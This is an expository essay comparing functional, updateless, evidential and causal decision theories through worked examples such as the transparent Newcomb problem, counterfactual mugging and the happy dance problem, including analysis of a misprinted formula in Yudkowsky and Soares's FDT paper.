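Suppose the forecast is for rain with probability 0.4, and that after such a forecast it rains with probability 0.8. Carrying an umbrella costs the agent 1 unit of utility, and getting wet costs 10. She sees a forecast of rain. If she updates on it, she compares these two figures:

Carrying the umbrella: −1

Leaving it at home: 0.8 × (−10) = −8

Carrying it is better by 7. An FDT agent uses the prior, in which the forecast might have been for dry weather. Her choice has no effect on the forecast, nor on how well she does when the forecast is dry, so R is the same for both options:

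Carrying the umbrella: 0.4 × (−1) + R = −0.4 + R

Leaving it at home: 0.4 × (−8) + R = −3.2 + R

Carrying it is now better by 2.8, which is 0.4 × 7. She makes the same choice, and only the scale is different.

On a day with a dry forecast, she sets a different variable. Suppose it rains on 5% of those days. Carrying the umbrella then contributes 0.6 × (−1) = −0.6 to her expected utility, and leaving it at home contributes 0.6 × 0.05 × (−10) = −0.3, so she leaves it. Her average utility over all days is −0.4 − 0.3 = −0.7.

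An agent who actually ignored the forecast would do worse. She would put the chance of rain at 0.35 every day, so she would always carry the umbrella and lose 1 a day. The FDT agent gains 0.3 a day from the forecast, although she never conditions on it. Her output for a rain forecast affects only the scenarios with that forecast, and it rains in most of those. The prior contains the connection between forecasts and weather, and she uses it by choosing a separate output for each forecast.

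This way of learning works only for observations that the prior covers. If P(x) is 0 and R is constant, every option has the same value, so equation (4) doesn't favor any of them. An agent who updates has a similar problem, since she cannot condition on an event with probability 0. *Embedded Agency* (2019) similarly notes that updateless decision theory (UDT) makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every situation she might end up in.

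### Avocado and hummus

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill argued that FDT gets ordinary learning wrong. Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, had commented on a draft that FDT is supposed to do well when judged by expected utility according to the prior for the decision problem. MacAskill thought this was a bad criterion and found it striking that Yudkowsky and Soares never mention it. Suppose he initially expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and has evidence that he prefers hummus. He should obviously choose hummus. He argued that avocado is better according to the prior, and that FDT would recommend it, as he understood Yudkowsky and Soares's paper.

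Demski replied that the best plan, judged by the prior, is for the agent to take whichever one it likes. Liking hummus and liking avocado are separate states of information, and the agent chooses a response to each. When the agent likes hummus, choosing avocado is worse than choosing hummus, even judged by the prior.

Equation (4) supports Demski. Suppose the agent initially thinks it 70% likely that she prefers avocado, and that tasting both gives the right answer 90% of the time. Her prior covers four possibilities:

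| | Tasting points to hummus | Tasting points to avocado |
|---|---|---|
| She prefers hummus | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| She prefers avocado | 0.07 | 0.63 |

The sandwich she prefers is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. The tasting suggested that she prefers hummus, so she sets FDT(P, G, hummus), which affects only the left-hand column. Choosing hummus contributes 0.27 and choosing avocado contributes 0.07, so she chooses hummus. If she had updated, she would have divided both numbers by the column's total, 0.34, and compared 0.79 with 0.21.

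Equation (4) has x as an input, so the agent can choose a sandwich based on the result of the tasting. That plan is worth 0.27 + 0.63 = 0.90, compared with 0.70 for always choosing avocado and 0.30 for always choosing hummus. MacAskill's conclusion would follow if the agent had to choose the same sandwich whatever the result. His criticism of the presentation is stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares define E as the expectation with respect to P, so the criterion is part of their formula, but they don't spell it out. Demski explained that they had concentrated on cases in which uncertainty about logic makes "expected utility according to the prior" hard to define.

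He also said that choosing by the prior is equivalent to updating in the sandwich case, but not always. The two approaches can recommend different choices when the agent's choice affects how likely she is to make the observation, or what she gets after a different observation.

### When the choice affects the observation

Judging by the prior and updating give different answers in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem because the agent's output affects what she sees. Two-boxing gains her $1,000 if the box is full, but it also makes a full box 99 times less likely, which an agent who has already updated ignores. An empty box becomes more likely, but this changes its contribution to her expected payoff by less than $1,000.

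MacDermott and colleagues compare evidential, causal and functional decision theory on this problem, each with and without updating. All three take both boxes when they update and one box when they don't. CDT without updating takes one box even though its graph contains only physical causes. The researchers conclude that FDT takes one box here because it does not condition on the observation, not because of how it treats logical dependence.

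### The counterfactual mugging

In the transparent boxes problem, an agent who sees a full box and leaves the $1,000 behind still gets $1,000,000. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case in which she gives up money and gets nothing in return. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tells her that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks her for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have paid her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay the $100 on tails.

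She hears about the game only after the toss, so she couldn't commit to paying in advance. If she had known earlier, Nesov notes, she could have signed a contract that would cost her $1,000 if she refused to pay. He also stipulates that she will never meet Omega again, and that the coin lands tails in nearly all the parallel worlds that some physicists believe in. She therefore can't justify paying by pointing to winnings in later rounds or to money that copies of her receive in other worlds.

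The coin lands tails with probability 0.5 whatever she would do, so her choice has no effect on whether Omega asks her for money. It does affect what she gets on heads:

| Output set for being asked | Contribution of tails | Contribution of heads (R) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 × (−$100) = −$50 | 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Judged by the prior, paying is worth $4,950. Once she has updated on tails, it is worth −$100.

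CDT and EDT agents both condition on having been asked, so they compare −$100 with $0 and refuse. According to LessWrong's *Counterfactual mugging*, an older reference entry, an agent should pay under UDT, while the answer under Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares don't discuss the case, but equation (4) clearly implies that an FDT agent pays, because Omega's prediction on heads depends on what she would do if asked and so changes with FDT(P, G, asked). An updateful FDT agent has the same graph but discards the heads scenarios, so she refuses.

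Intuitions about the case depend on how one describes it. According to LessWrong's current entry, Yudkowsky thinks most people would agree to pay if Omega were a regular part of their surroundings and often made such offers. Paying is easier to accept in that version partly because someone who pays today may profit later, so even a CDT agent would have a reason to pay.

For the single encounter, one reader of Nesov's post suggested imagining that the coin had landed heads. Omega tells the agent that it would have given her $10,000, but it predicted that she would have refused to pay on tails. She would then wish she were the sort of person who pays. Another reader objected that heads is no longer possible, so paying cannot improve her chances of getting anything. The two readers agree about the arithmetic but disagree about whether she should still use the prior.

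A symmetric version of the game strengthens the case for paying. Omega now asks the agent for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and afterwards pays her $10,000 if she would have paid on the other outcome. An agent who updates refuses either way and always ends up with nothing. An FDT agent pays either way and always ends up with $9,900, so she has not gambled and lost. A defender of updating can still reply, as two-boxers do in Newcomb's problem, that Omega has already made its prediction about the other outcome by the time it asks, so the agent is $100 better off if she keeps her money.

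The original counterfactual mugging may not be fair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, since on heads the agent does nothing and Omega rewards her for what she would have done on tails. LessWrong's *updateless dt* suggests that the standard of fairness varies with the theory. A problem is fair for an agent who updates if her payoff depends only on how she responds to what she actually observes, while an updateless agent's payoff may depend on how she would respond to any observation. The game is therefore fair only by the updateless standard.

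An agent who pays must also consider other things that might have happened. One comment on Nesov's post introduces No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent updates on the fact that she is talking to Omega, she can ignore No-mega. Under equation (4) she can't, because No-mega's payments are part of R, so her decision depends on how probable she once considered an encounter that she now knows isn't taking place. Let p be the prior probability that she meets No-mega instead of Omega. Being disposed to pay Omega is then worth (1 − p) × $4,950, and being disposed to refuse is worth p × $10,000, so she should pay only if p is below about 0.33. If she had thought the two equally likely, she would refuse.

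Everyday versions of the mugging tend to bring in other motives. Another commenter imagines a friend spending $100 to buy you one of the last two tickets in a $10,000 lottery. The ticket loses, and he asks you to reimburse him. Most people would pay him, but they would also want to keep the friendship, and the lottery would have paid out whether or not they were willing to reimburse him.

*Embedded Agency* describes a card game that has the same structure as the mugging but lacks this complication. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. They play once, and Bob is good at working out how Alice thinks. Suppose she draws a low card. If she shows it, she loses nothing. But if she is someone who shows low cards, Bob will conclude that any card she hides is high,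 and she will lose $1 if she draws a high one, for an average loss of $0.50. If she always hides her card, Bob can only say 1/2, and she loses $0.25 whichever card she draws. An agent who updates on seeing the low card shows it, while an FDT agent hides it and loses $0.25.

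## Choosing a policy instead of a single action

An agent who follows equation (4) changes one output of her decision function at a time. In the transparent boxes problem, she chose her output for a full box and held fixed q, the probability that she two-boxes on seeing an empty one. This worked because one-boxing was better for every value of q. In other problems, the best output for one observation depends on her output for another, and choosing them separately can produce a bad combination. Wei Dai described this difficulty in updateless decision theory (UDT) in February 2010, seven years before Yudkowsky and Soares published FDT.

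### The two versions of updateless decision theory

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai treats the world as a computer program that runs the agent's decision algorithm as one of its parts. The agent may not know which program the world is, so she considers a list of them. An execution history is a complete record of what a program does when it runs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formula for the first version of the theory, UDT1:

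EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

X is the input the agent has received and Y is a possible output. E is a combination of execution histories, one for each program, and the sum runs over all such combinations. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm returned Y on input X. Dai calls the source of these probabilities the agent's "mathematical intuition" and does not specify how it works. The agent returns the Y with the highest expected utility.

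As in equation (4), the input selects which output the agent evaluates, but she doesn't use it to rule out any possibilities. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and she receives a logarithmic score. Suppose the first ball was red. Her output for the input "red" affects her score only in the drawing orders that begin with a red ball, and the second ball is also red in 4/9 of those. Her average score is highest if she states the true frequency, so she says 4/9, just as she would after updating.

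The second version, UDT1.1, replaces the single output with a policy f, which assigns an output to every possible input:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

M(f, E) is now the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm followed f. The agent finds the best policy, f*, without looking at her input. She then looks at the input X and returns f*(X).

Dai made the change because of a game between two copies of an agent. The copies sit in separate rooms. One receives the input 1 and the other receives 2, and each must answer A or B. Each copy gets $10 if their answers differ and nothing if they match. Both want the combined payout to be as high as possible.

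A UDT1 agent with the input 1 chooses her output for that input only, so she has to rely on her beliefs about the other copy. Let r be the probability that the other copy answers A:

Answering A: (1 − r) × $20

Answering B: r × $20

The copy with input 2 makes the same calculation. If nothing in their shared prior distinguishes the two inputs, she uses the same r. Both copies then answer A if r is below 1/2 and B if it is above. If r is exactly 1/2, the options tie, and a shared rule for ties, such as taking the first option in the alphabet, gives the same answer in both rooms. Their answers match in every case, so they get nothing.

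A UDT1.1 agent compares four policies:

| Answer on input 1 | Answer on input 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two policies tie for best, but the tie is harmless because both copies choose from the same list before they consider their inputs. Both break the tie alphabetically, so they choose "A on 1, B on 2" and get $20.

A UDT1 agent would also succeed if she were already confident that the copy with input 1 answers A and the other answers B, because each copy would then do best by answering as expected. In general, changing one output of a best policy cannot improve it, but the same can be true of a worse policy.

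LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example in which we toss a coin, show the agent how it landed and let her choose between $10 and $20. We also simulate what she would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and we pay her nothing if the two choices differ. Suppose she sees heads, and let s be the probability that she would choose $20 on tails. Choosing $20 is worth s × $20 and choosing $10 is worth (1 − s) × $10, so a UDT1 agent takes the $10 if s is below 1/3. An agent who expects to take $10 on tails therefore also takes it on heads, and one who expects to take $10 on heads also takes it on tails. A UDT1.1 agent compares whole policies and always takes the $20.

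### The policy version of functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares mention their preferred version of FDT, in which the agent chooses a policy, only in two footnotes. They don't print a formula for it, but in the notation of equation (4) it would be:

π* = argmax over π of E(V | do(FDT(P, G) = π))

Here π is a policy, and the variable FDT(P, G) stands for the agent's whole policy instead of her output on one observation. After finding π*, she takes the action π*(x). Yudkowsky and Soares say that, "so far as we can tell", the choice between the two versions matters only in dilemmas with several agents.

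The coin game is a problem for this claim because only one agent plays it. The simulation could count as a second agent, since Yudkowsky and Soares say that in Newcomb's problem the FDT agent has, in effect, a twin in the predictor's mind. But by that standard the transparent boxes also involve several agents, and choosing single actions works well there.

A better test is whether the ranking of her outputs for one observation depends on her outputs for other observations. If it never does, she can start from any policy and reach the best one by improving one output at a time. If it does, this process may stop at a worse policy.

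### The asymmetric games argument

*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, a LessWrong post, turns against equation (4) Yudkowsky and Soares's complaint that CDT doesn't endorse its own use. It uses a variant of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Someone clones a deterministic agent, then randomly makes one copy a guard and the other an inmate. Each copy learns her own role and cannot communicate with the other. Their payoffs are:

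| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | Inmate 3, guard 4 | Inmate −5, guard 6 |
| Inmate defects | Inmate 5, guard −4 | Inmate −1, guard 0 |

The guard sets FDT(P, G, guard) and the inmate sets FDT(P, G, inmate). A function can return "cooperate" for one input and "defect" for the other, so neither output depends on the other. The post concludes that each will treat the other's action as fixed and defect. They get 0 and −1, when they could have had 4 and 3. Adding a shared computation that influences both outputs doesn't help, because intervening on one output cuts the arrow leading into it. An agent who foresaw the game would want to commit to cooperating in either role.

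A reader, Menotim, replied that the footnotes already solve the problem, because an agent who chooses a policy can choose to cooperate in both roles. The post's author agreed and added a correction, but was disappointed that the paper presents the other version.

Both sides of this exchange overlook something, however. An agent who uses equation (4) does not update on being the guard. In half of her prior she is the inmate, and the guard she faces is a copy whose action FDT(P, G, guard) determines. If the inmate cooperates, the two outputs for the guard are worth:

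Cooperating: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5

Defecting: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0.5

If the inmate defects, the figures are 0.5 and −0.5. Cooperating is better in both cases, and the same numbers apply when she chooses her output as the inmate. So she cooperates in either role, even though she chooses one action at a time.

The post's conclusion follows only if her prior already includes the fact that she is the guard. In that case choosing a policy wouldn't help her either, because if she cared only about her own payoff, she would prefer the policy in which the guard defects and the inmate cooperates, which would give her 6. Another LessWrong post, *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, similarly suggests that players of asymmetric games could cooperate by not updating on which side they are on. It adds that this requires a prior in which they might well have been on the other side.

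The objection to equation (4) based on Dai's game avoids this difficulty. An FDT agent who chooses single actions and expects to play the game would want to commit in advance to "A on 1, B on 2". An agent who follows equation (4) as printed would therefore sometimes prefer not to follow it, and the policy version fixes this problem in this game.

### Conditioning on "I do a if I see x"

FDT relies on causal graphs, but Dai doesn't. According to Soares, quoted on LessWrong, Dai hopes for an account closer to EDT, in which the agent conditions on logical facts. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential version of FDT of this kind, in which the agent conditions on her decision function outputting *a*. They set it aside because nobody has defined conditional probabilities that work when the supposed output is logically impossible.

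Even apart from this logical difficulty, an evidential theory without updating is hard to define. If an EDT agent only leaves out the observation, she conditions on doing a in general. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella after a forecast of rain would consider every day on which she carries one. The agent instead needs to condition her prior on "I do a if I see x", which can be interpreted in more than one way.

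Abram Demski illustrates the choice in *The Happy Dance Problem*, crediting the ideas mainly to his colleague Scott Garrabrant. An agent has a 50% chance of receiving $1,000. If she gets the money, she can do a happy dance, but the embarrassment would be as bad for her as losing $100. Dancing doesn't affect whether she gets the money, so she shouldn't dance. However, her prior makes it likely that she will dance.

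In logic, the plain if-then sentence "if I get the money, I dance" is false only when she gets the money and doesn't dance. Conditioning on it rules out that possibility and no other:

| | Prior | Given "if money, then dance" | Given "if money, then no dance" | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No money | 0.5 | 0.556 | 0.833 | $0 |
| Money, no dance | 0.1 | 0 | 0.167 | $1,000 |
| Money, dance | 0.4 | 0.444 | 0 | $900 |

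Dancing: 0.444 × $900 = $400

Not dancing: 0.167 × $1,000 = $167

So the agent dances. Both sentences are true if she gets no money, so conditioning on either one makes the money less likely. The policy of not dancing rules out getting the money and dancing, which had probability 0.4, and the policy of dancing rules out getting the money and not dancing, which had probability 0.1. Refusing to dance appears to lose her money only because she had expected to dance. With these payoffs, she dances whenever her prior probability of dancing, given the money, is above about 0.54.

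Garrabrant had earlier proposed conditioning on the conditional probability itself. The agent changes her probability of dancing given the money to 1 or 0 and otherwise stays as close as possible to her prior. The result depends on how one measures closeness. Suppose there are two observations and two actions, and each of the four combinations has probability 1/4. If the agent assumes that she takes the first action on the first observation, she rules out the second action on that observation. By one measure, she deletes this combination and gives each of the other three a probability of 1/3. This is the plain if-then reading again, and it reduces the probability of the first observation from 1/2 to 1/3. By Garrabrant's measure, the agent moves the excluded 1/4 to the first action on that observation, so the observation keeps its probability of 1/2.

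In the happy dance problem, the chance of getting the money now stays at 0.5. Dancing is worth 0.5 × $900 = $450 and not dancing is worth $500, so the agent doesn't dance. But she also leaves the probability of a full box unchanged when she faces the transparent boxes, so she takes both. Demski points out that her probabilities for actions and observations do not distinguish the two problems. The numbers in the table above could equally describe a predictor that tends to give money to people it expects to dance.

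One reader suggested using a causal graph and changing how the agent's action responds to the money. Demski replied that this is the same as Garrabrant's proposal, unless the agent can also identify parts of the predictor that she controls. Garrabrant had considered applying his method to both the agent and the predictor's model of her, but found this unsatisfying because she would have to know in advance where all her copies are.

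Demski's solution, again following Garrabrant, uses what he calls observation counterfactuals. "Her code would dance on seeing the money" can be true or false even when there is no money. In the happy dance problem, this fact about her code is independent of the money, so each of the first two rows below has the same proportions:

| | Would dance | Would not dance |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.4 | 0.1 |
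| No money | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Conditioning on either column leaves the probability of the money at 0.5, so she doesn't dance. But a predictor who examines the agent's code makes full boxes much more common for agents who would take only one box after seeing that it is full. Conditioning on that disposition raises the probability of a full box, so she takes one box.

The method gives the desired answer in both problems, but the agent must already know how her dispositions correlate with what she sees. Demski admits this is almost as mysterious as being given the probabilities of everything under each policy. Yudkowsky and Soares face a similar difficulty, since they assume the agent already has a correct graph.

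Another reader asked why an updateless agent, who presumably never dances, would have a prior in which she probably does. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem with the example, but replied that more accurate self-knowledge doesn't fix the plain if-then reading. An agent who is almost certain that she will dance sees refusing as a way to make the money nearly impossible, so she dances. An agent who is almost certain that she won't dance has the opposite reason not to, so either expectation is self-fulfilling. She could choose the better of the two, but she would then be asking how each policy would change her prior, which takes more than conditioning on a single distribution.

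### Twins who are not exact copies

The missing definition matters more if an evidential FDT would make better decisions. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that an evidential FDT would cooperate more reliably. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the dilemma, an agent and her psychological twin each get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Exact twins compute the same function, so when an FDT agent sets that function's output to "cooperate", she imagines both of them cooperating, and she cooperates.

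Real agents could only approximate FDT, using estimates and shortcuts, and two agents would rarely do so in the same way, so they would usually compute different functions. Both functions would derive from the ideal theory, but neither would depend on the other. An agent who intervenes on her own output therefore doesn't change the other agent's probability of cooperating. Defecting gains her an extra $1,000 whatever that probability is, as two-boxing does for a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem.

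An agent who conditions on her output can use the resemblance between them. Let c be the probability that the other cooperates given that she does, and d the probability given that she defects:

Cooperating: c × $1,000,000

Defecting: d × $1,000,000 + $1,000

She cooperates if c exceeds d by more than 0.001, so even a weak correlation is enough.

One defense of the version with interventions that the post considers is that the two agents might happen to use the same approximation. The post argues that this is too improbable because there are so many possible approximations. At these stakes, though, a probability above 1 in 1,000 would make cooperating worthwhile. Another defense is that both agents might follow the ideal theory exactly in simple problems such as this one and approximate it only in harder ones. The post treats each theory as a single table of answers to every problem, so it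 argues that the agents would have to separate simple problems from hard ones in exactly the same way. This argument is less convincing against equation (4), which has a separate variable for each input.

One reader objected that the logical variables in a graph are only modeling tools, so an agent could give two similar programs a common variable if that made the model useful. This would restore cooperation, but it again requires a rule for deciding when two functions are similar enough, and FDT has no such rule.

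The same question arises in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor models the agent's approximation of FDT, her prediction depends on that approximation, so the agent takes one box. If the predictor is just a very good psychologist, an agent who intervenes might take both boxes.

Conditioning also has a drawback, since it can bring back correlations that FDT was meant to ignore, such as the one between Cheryl's banana and her migraine. The post argues that such medical cases are unpersuasive because of the tickle defense. It concludes only that people who want an agent to cooperate with similar opponents should prefer conditional probabilities, and that there is no neutral measure by which either version is correct.

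### Separating dependence from updating

MacDermott and colleagues classify the theories by two features. One is how the agent supposes that she takes an option. She may condition on it, intervene in a graph of physical causes, or intervene in a graph that also includes logical dependence. The other is whether she updates. An agent who updates evaluates her action, ACT, and conditions on her observation, OBS. An agent who doesn't update evaluates her decision rule, which in a problem with a single decision amounts to her policy. With RULE as the variable for this decision rule, the six theories are:

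| Theory | Expected utility given | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | ACT, OBS | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | do(ACT), OBS | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | do(ACT), OBS, with logical dependence | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | RULE | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | do(RULE) | One box | One box | Defect |
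| FDT | do(RULE), with logical dependence | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The transparent boxes separate agents who update from those who don't. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, nobody observes anything relevant before choosing, so updating makes no difference, and the problem instead separates physical from logical dependence. An updateless CDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem because her decision rule is one of the physical causes of the prediction. But her rule doesn't cause her twin's. Their shared source code produces both, so a physical change to her rule would leave her twin's unchanged. An FDT agent imagines the code itself giving a different result, which changes both rules.

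MacDermott and colleagues hold that an agent acts as she would have committed to act only if she both chooses a rule and stops conditioning on her observations. They find it hard to construct a reasonable problem in which choosing a rule makes a difference to an agent who still conditions. For simplicity, they treat FDT as choosing the whole rule, although in equation (4) the agent chooses only her output for the present observation. Their classification therefore doesn't distinguish UDT1 from UDT1.1.

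Using decision rules also helps to state prediction problems consistently. Suppose the predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will take one box, whatever the agent sees. An agent could decide to take one box if box B is empty and both boxes if it is full. The predictor could not be reliable, because every prediction about this agent would be wrong. The version of the transparent boxes used here avoids this problem because the predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing a full box. MacDermott and colleagues recommend that an accurate prediction always depend on the agent's rule and not on the agent's eventual action.

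They also suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It needs no theory of logical causation and seems to disagree with FDT only in problems that philosophers consider poorly defined, such as the medical cases. Demski would object that including a variable for the agent's policy assumes the hardest part of the problem has been solved. Someone who had watched many similar agents and knew their policies could estimate the probabilities from those agents' results. But an agent who has only a prior over her observations and actions has no such data, and the happy dance problem shows that she cannot work out the probabilities from that prior.

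## Where the verbal descriptions and the formulas differ

MacDermott and colleagues classify FDT as a theory without updating. They note that the agent in the 2017 paper chooses only her output for the present observation, and warn readers not to confuse this with updating on that observation. Equation (4) supports this classification because it does not condition on the observation. However, some of Yudkowsky and Soares's sentences around the equation fit a theory with updating equally well, and their worked example does condition on the observation. Readers who follow the text can therefore arrive at a different theory from those who follow the formula, and the two theories may recommend different choices when the boxes are transparent.

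### The wording of the 2017 paper

Equation (1), the general form of expected utility, uses the probability of each outcome in a hypothetical scenario. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this scenario as one in which the agent performs action a "after receiving observations x". The description is accurate for EDT and CDT. Agents who follow those theories condition on OBS = x, so in every remaining possibility the agent has seen x and then does a.

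The verbal description is wrong for FDT. When an FDT agent sees a full box and evaluates two-boxing, the box in her hypothetical is probably empty, so in that hypothetical she probably has not seen a full box.

Schwarz used a point about English to argue that FDT should be stated in terms of outputs instead of acts. "If she did A, she would do A" is trivially true, so "if she did A" cannot describe a scenario in which she mostly doesn't do A. The long-run winnings of FDT agents also cannot determine what an English conditional means.

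Switching between acts and outputs also affects a formal claim. James Joyce's 1999 representation theorem shows that an agent whose preferences and judgments of likelihood satisfy certain axioms will want to maximize expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the theorem applies to FDT as well as to CDT. Schwarz doubts this, because the theorem requires that whatever the agent supposes is true in the scenario she is supposing. Imagine an agent who would take only one box if she saw that box B was empty. If she supposes that her output for a full box is two-boxing, the probability that she takes both boxes is only 0.01. Applying the theorem to outputs instead of acts might avoid this problem, since the supposed output does hold throughout the scenario, but it would still leave Schwarz's other worry, that supposing a mathematical falsehood makes the agent's probabilities incoherent.

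Another ambiguity is whether the agent's starting beliefs already take her observations into account. Yudkowsky and Soares say, of all three theories at once, that the world-model M can take several forms, one of which is a probability distribution "updated on her observations thus far". For FDT, they list M and the observations x as separate inputs, which suggests that M does not yet include x. But the notation would also make sense if M included x, because x would still be needed to select the variable she sets. In that case, she would update on x before applying equation (4), which can change her choice.

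The informal definition of FDT leaves the same question open. An FDT agent imagines that her output changes, along with everything that subjunctively depends on it, while "everything else is held fixed". She lets the contents of box B vary, because they depend on her output, but she should hold fixed whether the predictor has made a mistake this time, which does not. The definition does not specify whether she should keep the probability of a mistake at its prior value of 1% or at its value after she has seen a full box. Pearl's do operator works with either, since it preserves whatever probabilities the agent assigns to variables that are not downstream of her output.

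Two other passages are much clearer. Just after equation (4), Yudkowsky and Soares write that a CDT agent responds to an observation by conditioning, while an FDT agent responds by changing the variable she intervenes on. They repeat the point when they introduce the transparent boxes, writing that Fiona, their FDT agent, "does not react to observations by conditioning her distribution".

### A condition that should not be there

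In the next paragraph of their paper, Yudkowsky and Soares write that Fiona looks for the action a that maximizes this expression:

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, full) = a, OBS = full)

The expression opens three brackets and closes two. The missing bracket could go before the comma or at the end, and the meaning depends on which.

If it goes before the comma, OBS = full is a condition, as it is in the formula for CDT. Fiona sets her output and then keeps only the scenarios in which she sees a full box:

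One-boxing: $1,000,000

Two-boxing: $1,001,000

She would take both boxes, which contradicts the conclusion of the passage.

If the bracket goes at the end, OBS = full is inside the do operator. Fiona would set what she sees as well as what her output is. The prediction would still depend on her output, but she would act on her output for a full box even when box B was empty:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

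Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She would now take one box, but these are the figures for the original Newcomb's problem. With the misprint corrected, the paper's totals are $990,000 + $10q for one-boxing and $10,010 + $990q for two-boxing, where q is the probability that she two-boxes on seeing an empty box. No single value of q makes these totals match the original figures, because the one-boxing totals match only if q = 0 and the two-boxing totals only if q = 1.

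The terms containing q come from scenarios in which Fiona sees an empty box. Conditioning on a full box would have excluded those scenarios, and setting her observation to "full" would have made her output for an empty box irrelevant. The published totals therefore follow only if one deletes OBS = full or, equivalently, if setting OBS has no effect on anything else in the model. The term was probably carried over by mistake from the formulas for the CDT and EDT agents a few lines earlier, which both contain it.

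### Three ways to combine an intervention with an observation

The deleted condition would have told Fiona to intervene first and then condition. She could also condition first and then intervene, or not condition at all. To compare these rules, let u stand for all the circumstances that do not depend on the agent's output, such as whether the predictor is right this time. Together, u and her output a determine what she sees, obs(a, u), and how much utility she gets, v(a, u). Her actual observation is x. The three rules assign these values to a:

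No conditioning: Σ P(u) · v(a, u)

Intervene, then condition: Σ P(u | obs(a, u) = x) · v(a, u)

Condition, then intervene: Σ P(u | obs(A, u) = x) · v(a, u)

Each sum runs over all possible circumstances u. The capital A in the last line stands for the agent's actual output, which she may be uncertain about.

An agent who does not condition gives every circumstance its prior probability. An agent who intervenes first asks, for each possible output, which circumstances would have led to her observation if she produced that output, so the probabilities may differ between outputs. An agent who conditions first asks which circumstances probably did lead to her observation, given what she expected her output to be. She then uses those probabilities for every output, and lets the observation change if it depends on her output.

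In CDT the agent acts after she observes, so obs(a, u) equals obs(A, u) and the last two rules coincide. An FDT agent intervenes on FDT(P, G, full), which affects the prediction and therefore what she sees. If her output is one-boxing, she sees a full box only when the predictor is right, and if it is two-boxing, only when the predictor is wrong.

### The three rules with transparent boxes

Take q = 1, so that the agent picks up both boxes whenever box B is empty. Her payoff then depends on her output for a full box and on whether the predictor is right:

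| Output for a full box | Predictor right | Predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | Full box, $1,000,000 | Empty box, $1,000 |
| Two-box | Empty box, $1,000 | Full box, $1,001,000 |

Neither output is better in both columns, so the choice depends on how the agent weighs them.

If she does not condition, she gives the left column a weight of 0.99 in both rows. This is the calculation for equation (4). She one-boxes because $990,010 is more than $11,000.

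If she intervenes first and then conditions, she keeps only the cells with a full box, the top left and the bottom right, and compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000. She is assuming that the predictor is right if she one-boxes and wrong if she two-boxes. She two-boxes because she no longer accounts for how rarely the predictor is wrong.

Her choice would be the same if the predictor made only one mistake in a billion. But if the predictor cannot make mistakes, the bottom right cell has probability 0, so the value of two-boxing is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares have EDT agents ignore actions with probability 0. If she treated two-boxing the same way, she would one-box, and her decision would depend on whether the chance of error is tiny or zero.

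### When the agent conditions first

Yudkowsky and Soares do not work through the remaining rule, but their model contains everything needed to do so except r, the prior probability that the agent's output for a full box is one-boxing.

There are two ways in which she could come to see a full box. Either her output is one-boxing and the predictor is right, which has probability 0.99r, or her output is two-boxing and the predictor is wrong, which has probability 0.01 × (1 − r). Once she has seen the full box, the probability that the predictor is right is

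α = 0.99r / (0.99r + 0.01 × (1 − r))

She now intervenes on her output. Whether the predictor is right does not depend on it, so she uses α in both rows of the table:

One-boxing: α × $1,000,000 + (1 − α) × $1,000

Two-boxing: α × $1,000 + (1 − α) × $1,001,000

One-boxing is better if α × $999,000 is greater than (1 − α) × $1,000,000, which means that α must be above 1000/1999, or just over one half. In terms of r, she one-boxes if r is above 1000/99,901, or about 1%. Other values of q barely change this threshold. Some examples:

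| Prior probability of one-boxing, r | Probability that the predictor is right, α | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.9999 | $999,898 | $1,102 |
| 50% | 0.99 | $990,010 | $11,000 |
| 10% | 0.917 | $916,750 | $84,333 |
| 1% | 0.5 | $500,500 | $501,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.090 | $91,074 | $910,836 |

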